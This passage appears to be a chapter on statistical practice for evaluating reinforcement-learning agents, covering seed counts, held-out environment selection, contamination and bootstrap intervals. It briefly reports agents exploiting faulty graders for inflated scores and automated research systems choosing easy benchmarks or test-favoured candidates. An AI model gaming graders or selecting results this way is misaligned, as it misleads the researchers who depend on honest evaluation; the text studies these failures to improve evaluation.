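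Confirming a true difference of 3.4 points with 80% power would take this many runs of each method, with one test per run:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Edits spreadsheets | 5 |
| OfficeQA | Answers questions about US Treasury documents | 10 |
| ALFWorld | Does household tasks in text | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench | Works in a command line | 23 |

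For a margin of 1.2 points, Terminal-Bench would need 181 runs per method. With one run per method, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench would pick the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same comparison on the other benchmarks would be right 51% to 73% of the time.

Testing each run more times can reduce the number of runs needed when test noise is larger than the spread between runs. Suppose test noise is 3.7 points and the spread between runs is 1.8 points, which is consistent with the total for Terminal-Bench. Confirming a 3.4-point difference then takes 23 runs per method with one test each, but only 7 with eight tests each. The team would still need at least 5 runs per method, however many tests it added.

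The same noise harms the methods, since they use test scores to decide which changes to keep. On Terminal-Bench, choosing between two candidate skills based on one attempt at each task identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues also retested every version that two of the methods produced. The scores recorded during the process had risen by 7 to 9 points, but on retesting the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. An RL team that saves many versions of its agent and keeps the one with the best single score risks the same error.

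Some published gains, at 10 to 40 points, were far too large to be noise. The researchers examined the biggest of these on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from faults in the grading. For example, one grader counted every spreadsheet formula as an empty cell, so an agent could score higher by writing plain numbers. Giving the original agent one more sentence of instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain. After the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

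More runs would not have exposed this problem. An agent that exploits a faulty grader does so in every run, so the gain looks large, consistent and highly significant. A team should check how an environment scores answers before running more seeds.

The counts in the table do not carry over to RL because these methods never change the weights. Zeng and colleagues say that training the weights may behave differently. The power formula still applies, but an RL team needs its own estimate of the spread between runs.

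### How many seeds an RL gain needs

One such estimate comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors. Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, which gives these counts for comparing two methods. The last column applies the same formula when the comparison is a fixed model with a well-measured score:

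| True gain | Seeds per method, comparing two methods | Seeds, against the model before training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 8 |
| 3 points | 44 | 22 |
| 2 points | 99 | 50 |

By this standard, one to three runs are too few to show that a training method improves scores by 2 or 3 points. But the 5-point spread comes from one practitioner's projects. The number of seeds needed is proportional to the square of the spread, so a spread of 2 points would reduce the 16 seeds to 3, before any small-sample correction.

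The spread in the formula has to be the spread between separate training runs, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Variation between saved versions of one run doesn't qualify, because those versions share a seed. The margin of error from a limited number of test questions doesn't qualify either. Verma claimed from a single seed that a compressed 4-bit format matched the standard 16-bit format in quality, and later retracted the claim because it did not hold up under this calculation.

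Reducing the spread in scores can take less compute than adding seeds. In Verma's experiments, scores in the 4-bit format varied about a third as much between seeds, which cut the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. A team can also reduce the spread that comes from testing by using more tasks and fixed test settings. The choice of settings can affect the result more than the seed does. One trained model scored 16.7 points higher than the model it was compared with under one way of generating answers, but 23.6 points lower when the test allowed it to reason at length first.

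The spread between runs on one benchmark usually overestimates the spread in a study with many environments. It combines sigma_s, which affects an agent in every environment, with the run-by-environment interaction, which partly averages out. With the values from the earlier worked example (sigma_s of 2 and an interaction of 3), the spread between runs would be √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points in one environment, but only about 2.1 points when averaged over 16.

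### Splitting a budget between environments and runs

Suppose a team has a fixed budget, and let c_S be the cost of one training run and c_E the cost of adding one environment. When each environment has enough tasks, the variance of the average gain is close to:

tau²/E + sigma_s²/S

Adding one environment lowers the first term by about tau²/E², so each dollar spent on environments lowers the variance by tau²/(E²·c_E). Each dollar spent on runs lowers it by sigma_s²/(S²·c_S). If one of these is larger, the team can do better by moving money towards it. The best split makes them equal, and rearranging gives:

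E/S = (tau/sigma_s) × √(c_S/c_E)

A team should add environments when gains vary more between environments than between runs, and when training is expensive compared with setting up an environment.

For example, take a tau of 6 points and a sigma_s of 2, as before. Suppose a training run costs $4,000, and installing an environment, connecting the agent and checking the scoring costs $1,000. The formula gives (6/2) × √4 = 6 environments per run. With $30,000, the team can afford 3 runs and 18 environments. The table compares this with other ways to spend the same money:

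| Runs | Environments | Standard error | Average gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

Two to four runs are nearly as good as the best split, so rough estimates of tau and sigma_s are enough. As before, the real power is somewhat lower because the team has to estimate both. More runs give a better estimate of sigma_s, which is a good reason to prefer three or four to two when the standard errors are this close.

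If sigma_s were 5 points, as in Verma's experiments, the ratio would drop to 2.4 environments per run. The best split would be 5 runs and 10 environments, and the study could detect only gains of about 8 points or more. If sigma_s stayed at 2 points but a run cost $400,000, the ratio would rise to 60.

The formula also works for comparing two training methods, with S as the number of runs of each method and tau as the spread of the difference between the methods. The run variance and the training cost both double, so their ratio stays the same. The formula leaves out the cost of testing every agent in every environment, which can be large for long tasks. When testing is expensive, the team should use somewhat fewer runs and environments, and fewer tasks in each environment.

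A similar formula gives the number of tests per agent: M = (sigma_m/sigma_s) × √(cost of a training run / cost of a test). If sigma_m is 1.5, sigma_s is 2 and a training run costs 100 times as much as a test, the formula gives seven or eight tests.

### If the team can train only once

Many teams will object that these numbers are unrealistic. The largest training runs take so much computing power that nobody will repeat one 16 times, or even twice, to estimate a standard deviation. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that even on much smaller problems, RL researchers cut the number of runs as their benchmarks needed more computing power.

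One training run is enough for many purposes. A company that releases an agent usually needs to know how well that particular agent works, because its customers won't use the agents that other seeds would have produced. The company can make a strong claim about its agent by testing it in many environments, and it can spend the money it saves on training on those environments.

The company cannot make an equally strong claim about the training method, because with one run the standard error can never fall below sigma_s. If tau is 6 and the company tests its agent in 30 environments, the average gain would have to exceed about 4.5 points to be statistically significant evidence about the method when sigma_s is 2, and about 10 points when sigma_s is 5. A gain of 20 points from one run is therefore good evidence that the method can work, provided the grading is sound, but a gain of 3 points is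 not.

One run also provides little evidence about reliability. By the same calculation used for failures in environments, one success is compatible with a method that fails up to 95% of the time.

The company can't estimate sigma_s from one run, so it has to get an estimate elsewhere, usually by repeating the training on a smaller model. It then has to assume that the large model would vary by a similar amount, which may be wrong. On SpreadsheetBench, Zeng and colleagues found that one method's results had a standard deviation between runs of 12.2 points with a small model, but only about 4 points with two other models. Another method varied by less than 1 point with the same small model. An estimate is most credible when it comes from repeated runs of the same method on several model sizes, and the company should plan with the largest standard deviation it finds.

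Verma accepts single-seed results when they average many separate measurements, as with text generation speed, but not as evidence of a small gain from training or of stable training. A paper with one run can report its agent's average gain across a stated population of environments, with an interval that accounts for the choice of environments and tasks. If it also credits the training method, it should give the number of runs and the assumed value of sigma_s, so readers can see how much of the claim depends on that assumption.

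## Choosing the held-out environments without favouring the result

The counts so far assume randomly drawn held-out environments. In practice, researchers usually pick them by hand, sometimes after seeing results, and a hand-picked set can show a clear gain even when training had no effect.

### The best four of twelve

Suppose a team tests its agent in 12 environments. Training made no difference on average, and the measured gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points. The team reports only the four largest gains. If the gains follow a normal distribution, those four will typically be about 9.8, 6.7, 4.8 and 3.2 points, averaging 6.1.

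A reader who saw only those four results would find them convincing, because all four are gains, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.6 points, and the p-value is about 0.02. Reporting only the best results raises the average and makes the agent look more consistent than it is.

Dropping just a few bad results has a smaller effect:

| Environments reported, out of 12 | Expected average gain if the true average is zero |
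|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 |
| Best 10 | 1.6 |
| Best 8 | 3.1 |
| Best 6 | 4.5 |
| Best 4 | 6.1 |

A team can favour the result without meaning to. Perhaps one environment kept crashing, another needed an awkward command format, and a third was arguably not a fair test of reasoning. Each may be a good reason to leave an environment out, but the average score rises if the team looks for such reasons only where the agent did badly.

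RL researchers have long been free to choose which environments they test on. *Atari-5* (2022) points out that there was no standard subset of Atari games, so the DQN paper used seven games and the A3C paper used five. The choice of games can change how agents rank. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares eight agents on 57 Atari games, and in 15 of the games at least 8 of the 28 pairs of agents finish in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

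*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) named this problem after finding that a different choice of tasks could change which method looked best. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing four datasets to suit a given method, about as many as most studies in that field report, a researcher could have presented 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three.

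Choosing which datasets to report can make even a bad method look good. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately poor method that beat the standard one on all twenty datasets reported, which came from a much larger collection. An outsider has essentially no way to tell whether researchers chose such a subset before or after computing the results.

### One benchmark, three winners

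Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this problem in RL, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, which took nearly a million GPU hours. These algorithms learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. Each dataset pairs an environment with one set of recordings, so the same environment can appear in several datasets, for example with recordings from a human in one and a scripted controller in another.

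All ten algorithms ran on the 57 datasets that involve continuous control, such as operating a robotic hand. An algorithm called ACT came first overall. The researchers then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often a different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures:

| Environment–dataset pairs in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
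| 10 | 24.70% |
| 12 | 23.80% |
| 15 | 20.80% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

With 25 pairs, the rate was still about 10%. These rates probably understate the problem for a claim about a wider population, because a subset of 20 contains over a third of the 57 datasets, so its results will partly match those of the full set. But the strongest algorithms often had similar overall scores, so choosing the wrong one might make little difference to performance.

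Those subsets were random, but Omi and colleagues also searched the 8,000 for ones that favoured particular algorithms. ACT came first on one subset of 12 pairs, DT on one of 10, and BCQ on another of 12. None of these subsets is suspiciously small, since the original DT paper used 12 pairs for continuous control. Across the full benchmark, BCQ did best on a group of maze tasks and DT on the robotic hand, so a subset with many mazes will tend to favour BCQ.

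The study also tested up to 200 combinations of settings, such as learning rate, for each algorithm on each dataset. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 algorithm–dataset pairs, or 83% after removing outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. If a team tries 50 settings for its own method and one for its competitor's, running more seeds will not make the comparison fair.

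The study ranked algorithms, and it tested each policy in the same environment that its training data came from. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a small held-out set would mislead a team about its agent's gain in new environments.

### Sets that only look balanced

A more careful team might build a balanced set, with equal numbers of easy and hard environments or of games and websites. Psychologists have long balanced sets of words in the same way, but *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* (Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues, 2019) found that balance offers little protection against choosing a set that favours the result.

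Psychologists may, for example, test whether people recognize common words more easily than rare ones by choosing 50 common and 50 rare words that match on other features known to matter. Liben-Nowell and colleagues had recognition scores for 1,081 words from 94 people who had tried to identify them through background noise. For each of the three word properties they studied, they looked at the scores while choosing words and built one matched pair of lists that showed a strong positive effect and another that showed a strong negative one.

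They then had a program select matched lists 5,000 times without using the scores. One of the properties was the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a word's sound-alikes also sound like each other. Only 2.1% of the selections showed a significant effect of clustering, which was negative in 41 and positive in 64. Earlier studies with hand-matched words had reported a negative effect.

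Matched lists also missed real effects. Word frequency has a clear effect across all 1,081 words, but 27% of the selections did not show it. Liben-Nowell and colleagues recommend larger sets of words that better represent the whole population. An RL team can still benefit from balancing the types of environment, as long as it draws environments at random within each type.

### When an AI system picks the benchmarks

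Some AI systems now plan experiments, run them and write the papers. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two of these systems would pick easy benchmarks. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, and gave each dataset a random five-letter name. They asked the systems to choose four. In one version, the systems also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets.

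Without those scores, one system, The AI Scientist v2, chose 18.0% of its datasets from the easiest of five levels, close to the 20% expected by chance. With the scores, it chose 47.1% from that level. The other system, Agent Laboratory, showed no preference for easy datasets, but it picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, even though the order was random.

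Both systems chose before running any experiments, so they were not hiding bad results. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, a team that asks an AI system for "a representative set" of environments may not get one. Selecting environments with a random number generator would work better and takes only a few lines of code.

Poor choices are also hard to spot afterwards. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI reviewer only the finished papers, it judged whether the benchmark selection was inappropriate with 57.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 72.5% when it also had the logs and code. A team that automates its evaluation should therefore publish its logs and code.

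### Dropping environments where the base model scores near zero

Researchers often leave out environments that the model almost never solves before training. This may be reasonable, since an environment that the model fails both before and after training cannot show which version is better. But environments where training did not help are still evidence about the average gain. Suppose the model gains an average of 5 points in 24 environments and solves nothing before or after training in another six. The average gain is 5 points if the researchers drop those six and 4 points if they keep them.

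The effect on raw scores can be larger. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) recalculates one method's published average over eight datasets and finds that leaving out the three lowest scores would raise it by up to 8.7 percentage points.

One sign of this problem is a results table with fewer environments than the collection they came from, especially if the paper does not explain the cutoff. To avoid the problem, the team should set the cutoff before training, report how many environments this removed, and give the average with and without them. The team also has to narrow its claim to environments where the base model sometimes succeeds. Omi and colleagues filtered out some datasets with near-zero rewards, but disclosed this and still released the results.

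### Picking checkpoints or settings on the test set

When a team tests every checkpoint (saved version) of its agent in the held-out environments and reports the best score, those environments are no longer held out. If ten checkpoints are equally good and chance shifts each one's average score by about 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.3 points better than it is.

Automated research systems make this mistake too. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory sets of five candidate experiments, then reversed the order of the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that candidate before the change but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

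Readers should be suspicious if a paper reports a different checkpoint for each environment or leaves out how the team chose its settings. A team can avoid the problem by making all such choices in separate development environments, then testing the final agent once in the held-out ones.

A team that has tuned on its test set can still disclose this and test again on data it has not used. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system whose final settings were tuned on 120 public puzzles. The system scored 76.1% on those puzzles and 72.9% on puzzles not used in its development. The paper interprets the small difference as a sign of limited overfitting. That is plausible, but with 120 puzzles the first score alone has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true difference could be zero or considerably larger.

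### Reusing a public set for years

Public test sets become less reliable measures of generalization over time, even if every team follows the rules. Researchers keep the methods that score well and abandon the others, so the field gradually overfits to the set. The tasks and their solutions also spread across the internet and end up in training data.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs used in the study of repeated tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a check in which GPT-5 prompted three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to elicit information about the task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Google's model, given only a task's identification number, repeated parts of the task description and the exact code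 change that fixed the problem.

Contamination also appeared in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

Another sign is a lower score on fresh tasks of the same kind. For ARC, a series of visual-puzzle benchmarks, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that scores drop by 10–20% from public to private tasks. Only 13 of the 66 papers it surveys report both scores.

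An old public set is still useful for development, but the final test needs environments that the public has never seen. Anyone who publishes a set can protect it with a password and include a "canary string", a unique random text that helps developers keep the files out of their training data. A replacement set may also contain broken tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro to replace an older set, then audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

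### Near-copies of the training environments

A held-out environment may differ little from the training environments. If an agent trains in one first-person maze with keys and doors, a second maze with the same controls mostly tests whether it can handle another level of the same game. Keeping the held-out environments secret does not solve this problem. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that developers can overfit even to private puzzles if these closely resemble public ones in the training data. The paper's view is that this has happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, by accident or on purpose.

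The team can check whether any held-out environments are related to a training environment, for example through shared commands. If the gains are large in closely related environments and near zero elsewhere, the claim should cover only those closely related environments.

Holding out whole families of environments from the start is better. Omi and colleagues did this when testing a tool that predicts which algorithm will suit a dataset. Their 57 continuous-control datasets came from 30 families, and before testing the tool on each dataset, they removed that dataset's entire family from the tool's training data.

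### Environments described in the pretraining text

Developers train language models on public text, which may include the code, papers and example transcripts for well-known environments. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of this contamination. In the more severe form, the training data contain the test items or close copies of them. In the milder form, the data contain many examples of the same kind of task, so the model can follow a familiar pattern instead of working out what to do.

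Comparing the trained agent with the same model before RL removes part of the problem, because both had the same pretraining. But RL may teach the agent to make better use of what it learned in pretraining, such as ALFWorld's commands. That gain would not carry over to software that nobody has written about.

A model's reasoning can reveal that it trained on data from a benchmark. The ARC Prize team gave Gemini 3 ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists more systematic checks, such as searching the training data for overlapping text, asking the model to complete a canary string, and using tests created after the training data ends. Outside teams can rarely search the training data, and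 a model that fails to recite a test may still have trained on it.

Hiding an environment's name does little to make it held out. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests agents on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with the names removed, but warns that a model may still recognize a game from how it looks or behaves, and does not present the results as a held-out evaluation.

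Newly generated environments are a stronger remedy. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents in a fictional world, then tests them in a new one of the same size and another ten times larger. The agents did similarly well in both, though slightly worse in the larger one, so they had not simply memorized the facts of their training world. But the new worlds come from the same generator as the training world, so they are closer to new tasks than to new environments.

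A team can also reverse the usual meanings of things in an environment, so that prior knowledge misleads the agent. *AutoEnv* includes such environments, and models scored slightly higher in them than in the ordinary ones. A controlled experiment showed that reversing the meanings makes tasks harder, so the reversed environments were probably simpler in other ways. The comparison is fair only between an ordinary and a reversed version of the same environment.

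### Drawing the list

A team can avoid most of these problems by choosing its environments in this order:

1. List every environment that meets the conditions in the written claim, and check that each one runs and scores answers correctly.
2. Group the environments by type, and keep close relatives together.
3. Draw the held-out environments at random within each type, using a random seed that others can check.
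4. Draw a second set in the same way and seal it, ideally by giving it to someone outside the team.
5. Publish the list with a date before training starts, as part of a preregistered plan if there is one.
6. Report the result for every environment drawn, including any that crashed or that the agent failed completely.

Suppose 60 unrelated environments meet the conditions: 30 games, 18 websites and 12 household simulators. A held-out set of 14 would have seven games, four websites and three household simulators. Reserving another 14 as a sealed set would leave 32 environments for training and development.

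Drawing environments within each type also makes the average gain more precise, because the mix of types no longer varies by chance. If differences between types account for 30% of the variance in gains, 14 environments drawn this way give about as precise an average as 20 drawn from the whole list.

The sealed set still gives a clean result if the team has made choices based on the first set, even by accident. The team should open it only once, after all decisions are final. Comparing the two sets' averages is a weaker check for bias. With 14 environments in each set and a tau of 6 points, the difference would have to be nearly 5 points to be statistically significant, so a smaller bias could easily go unnoticed.

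*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a large benchmark, splits its environments into 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing models that run on another company's servers, and a fully private set for its competition.

### Thirty environments out of 200

Zhu and colleagues followed several of these steps when they held out 30 of their 200 visual games and puzzles at random. Twenty of the 30 are single-turn puzzles and ten require several turns. The table gives average scores in these held-out environments for the 4-billion-parameter model:

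| Training | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 environments drawn at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 environments selected by the new method | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| The same 30, with gradually increasing difficulty | 22.1 | 16.8 |

The random draw supports a claim about the pool of 200, but the pool is not a random sample of anything wider. It combines existing collections of games and puzzles, so the draw does not represent websites, office software or even games in general. Some environments in the pool are also very similar to each other. For instance, three of the environments the new method selected for training are first-person rooms the agent has to cross, and a random draw could easily have held out a fourth.

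The held-out environments also influenced the method somewhat. The method selects training environments that together cover a list of abilities, and the researchers compiled that list from all 200 environments, including the 30 they held out. The agent never trained on those 30, but the selection used information about what they require. Leaving them out when compiling the list would have taken no extra work. The researchers also used the same 30 to compare versions of the method. Any resulting bias may be small, but a sealed set would have helped to measure it.

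### Random draws and deliberately hard cases

Some researchers argue that a well-designed selection can beat a random one. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) tried to reproduce the ranking of models on a large benchmark using only a few of its datasets. The datasets were chosen to differ as much as possible in measurable features, without looking at any model's results. For time series classification, the best method needed only five of 112 datasets to produce a ranking that correlated 0.95 with the full one. Designed subsets also beat random ones on language tasks, but were barely better for recommender systems. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024), random selection did best.

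Designed selection therefore works when researchers know which features affect the results. RL teams rarely know this about their environments, and they usually want to estimate an average gain rather than reproduce a ranking. Drawing environments at random within each type is a reasonable compromise, because it uses what the team knows and randomizes the rest.

Random draws often miss rare problems. If 5% of environments give no error messages, a random set of 14 has a 49% chance of containing none of them. A team that worries about such environments has to add them deliberately. *ARC-AGI-3* is a large-scale example of deliberate selection, because its designers made the private environments harder than the public ones and unlike them. Success on them is impressive, but the average score does not estimate performance in any natural population of environments.

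Choosing hard cases by their scores can also inflate the measured gain from training. Suppose the base model's true success rate is 30% in each of 12 environments, and the team measures it with 100 tasks in each. By chance, the four lowest scores will average about 25%. If the team calls these four the hard cases and compares the trained agent with those same scores, it will find a gain of about 5 points even if training did nothing. This is the best-four-of-twelve problem again, and the team can avoid it by retesting the base model after choosing the environments and using the new scores for the comparison.

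A team that tests on both randomly drawn environments and hard cases should report the results for each separately, because a pooled average would depend on how many hard cases the team chose to add.

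## Combining results across environments

After measuring the gain in each environment, a team usually summarizes the results as one number with an interval around it. The number can hide failures in individual environments, and the interval most RL papers use accounts for the uncertainty from new training runs but not from new environments.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Success rates already share a scale, but one game may award thousands of points while the web shop's reward never exceeds 1. The usual solution is to rescale each environment's scores between two reference points:

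scaled score = (score − low) / (high − low)

In Atari studies, the low point is usually the score of an agent that acts at random, and the high point is an average human's score. Suppose a random agent scores 200 points in a game and a human scores 5,200. An agent that improves from 1,200 points to 1,700 moves from 0.2 to 0.3 on this scale, a gain of 10 percentage points.

The reference points used to scale scores affect the average. Bellemare and colleagues found that with one choice of scaling, a method called LSH looked far better on average than its competitors, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon. Dividing by the score before training is especially risky, because an improvement from 1% to 3% then counts as a 200% gain, while one from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%.

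Giving every environment equal weight can also distort the average. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) warns that a set may contain many slight variants of one domain, which then counts for more than the others. If an agent gains 10 points in each of six similar mazes but none in a web shop or a card game, the plain average is 7.5 points. Averaging the mazes first and then the three kinds of environment gives 3.3 points. A team should choose the weights before it sees the gains.

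### Eight gains summarized six ways

Suppose an agent's gains in eight held-out environments are −30, −22, 1, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 20 points. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 |
| Median | 7 |
| Interquartile mean | 6 |
| Mean of the worst quarter | −26 |
| Worst case | −30 |
| Environments that improved | 6 of 8 |

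A paper could truthfully report a gain of 6 points in the interquartile mean (IQM), and few readers would guess that the agent had collapsed in two environments. The IQM excludes those two, along with the two best. If both losses doubled, the IQM and the median would stay the same, but the mean would fall to −6.

This also happens with real results. *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, compares several methods on mazes and other control tasks. One version of its own method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapses on some seeds in the two hardest mazes and the IQM trims those seeds. The paper reports both rankings and explains the difference.

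*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) recommends a measure that includes the worst results if the goal is to find algorithms that work reliably on every problem, and it uses the mean. The mean also suits a claim about the average gain because it estimates that gain directly. The median and IQM describe a typical environment, which is useful as long as the paper states that this is what they describe.

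The worst case is hard to compare between studies because it tends to get worse as a study tests more environments. With a tau of 6 points and normally distributed gains, the lowest of four gains will be about 6 points below the average, and the lowest of 16 will be about 11 points below.

### The Atari study behind current practice

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) popularized the IQM in RL. The paper studies Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Most earlier papers using the benchmark trained each algorithm three or five times per game and reported the median score across games without a confidence interval.

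The researchers trained five published algorithms, and a variant of one, 100 times on each game. They then repeatedly sampled a few of these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. Medians from few runs were also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the typical median from five runs differed from the median of all 100 by 0.03 on the human scale, which is over a third of SPR's 0.08 advantage over a competitor.

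To see how many runs a real improvement would need, Agarwal and colleagues compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised artificially. With the median, it took 25 runs to confirm a 25% improvement and 100 runs to confirm a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean (IQM) needed far fewer. They therefore recommended reporting the IQM with a stratified bootstrap confidence interval, along with performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that exceed each possible score and so keep failures visible.

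These recommendations are still in use. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports the IQM and performance profiles for the same 26 games, with five seeds each.

The IQM suits raw Atari scores, where the extreme values are often very high. In the longer version of the benchmark, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond, which inflated their means. In a study of generalization, the extreme values may instead be large losses in new environments, which readers most need to see.

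### How the stratified bootstrap works

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data already collected. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) describes a typical example with 56 Atari games and three training runs per game, or 168 scores in total:

1. For each game, draw three scores at random from that game's three. A score goes back into the pool after each draw, so one may appear twice and another not at all.
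2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, of the 168 drawn scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps 50,000 times.
4. Sort the 50,000 results and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

"Stratified" means that the drawing happens separately within each game. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against their large collection of runs. It worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

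With only a few runs per game, the bootstrap standard error tends to be too small, because a small sample usually varies less around its own average than around the true one. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) gives the example of a survey with two people in each group, where the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √(1/2). With three runs per game, the factor is √(2/3), so the standard error is about 18% too small. Drawing more resamples makes the calculation more repeatable but does not correct this error. The paper suggests 10,000 resamples for routine use.

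### New runs, same environments

Each of the 50,000 resamples includes all 56 games, so differences between games don't widen the interval. The interval shows how much the result might change if someone trained the algorithm again on the same 56 games. In the terms used earlier, it treats the games as a fixed factor.

Agarwal and colleagues define a confidence interval in terms of repeating the experiment "using a different set of runs". In an appendix, they describe a version that also resamples the games, which they say addresses the different question of what to expect "with a different set of tasks". The resulting intervals were much wider, partly because some games are harder than others. Those differences in difficulty would matter less for gains over a baseline.

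Suppose each of the eight invented gains is the average of three training runs, and the runs vary by about 3 points within each environment. The stratified bootstrap gives an interval for the mean gain of about −0.5 to 1.5 points, while an interval that treats the eight environments as a sample runs from −14 to 15. The narrow interval is reasonable for those eight environments, but it is almost no help in predicting the gain in a ninth.

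The standard recipe also causes a problem in studies of held-out environments. It draws runs separately within each game, which makes sense for Atari because researchers train a separate agent for each game. But when the same three agents are tested in every held-out environment, an agent that is better everywhere raises all the scores together, and separate drawing ignores that correlation. With 16 environments and the values from the earlier worked example (sigma_s of 2 and an interaction of 3), separate drawing gives a standard error from training of about 0.5 points, when the correct figure is 1.2. The team should draw whole agents and keep each agent's results together.

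Treating environments as fixed can be a sensible choice. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a benchmark of 15 simulated phone apps and never resample the apps, because they chose them by hand. They do resample everything inside each app. In their simulations, intervals that ignored this variation and allowed only for repeated attempts contained the true average 17% of the time. Also resampling the apps' data, appearance and starting screens raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to the intended 95%. That 95% applies to the average over the same 15 apps, so a claim about other apps would require resampling the apps too.

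*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune machine learning models, labels its interval properly. It computes the interval by resampling tasks within each research category, and states that the interval reflects the choice of tasks, not variation between repeated runs.

### Three intervals for new environments

The team can bootstrap the results by resampling whole environments. For a set of eight, they draw eight environments with replacement, keep all the results from each one together, calculate the mean gain, and repeat this many times. The rliable software library, released by Agarwal and colleagues, has an option for resampling tasks. The team can also resample the agents each time to cover new training runs.

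The bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are few environments. For example, Xi and colleagues' 7B web-shop agent has gains from four environments, which can be drawn with replacement in only 256 ordered ways. The middle 95% of the resulting averages runs from −0.2 to 9.7. The t-interval calculated earlier was about twice as wide, from −5.3 to 14.8.

If all four gains are positive, as they were for the 3B web-shop agent, every resampled average is also positive, so the bootstrap interval must exclude zero. However, four positive gains out of four are not significant by the sign test.

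**Use a t-interval on the gains.** This applies the earlier t formula, whose larger multiplier allows for a poorly estimated spread, to one average gain per environment. If gains are normally distributed, the two methods compare roughly as follows:

| Environments | Width of bootstrap interval compared with t-interval | How often the "95%" bootstrap interval contains the true average |
|---|---|---|
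| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 6 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |

With fewer than about ten environments, the t-interval is the better default. It still depends on the gains being roughly normally distributed, and it cannot account for kinds of failure that don't appear in the sample.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also advises against bootstrap intervals in AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items, based on simulations. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. If the same cutoff applied to environments, most studies of held-out environments would have too few for an interval.

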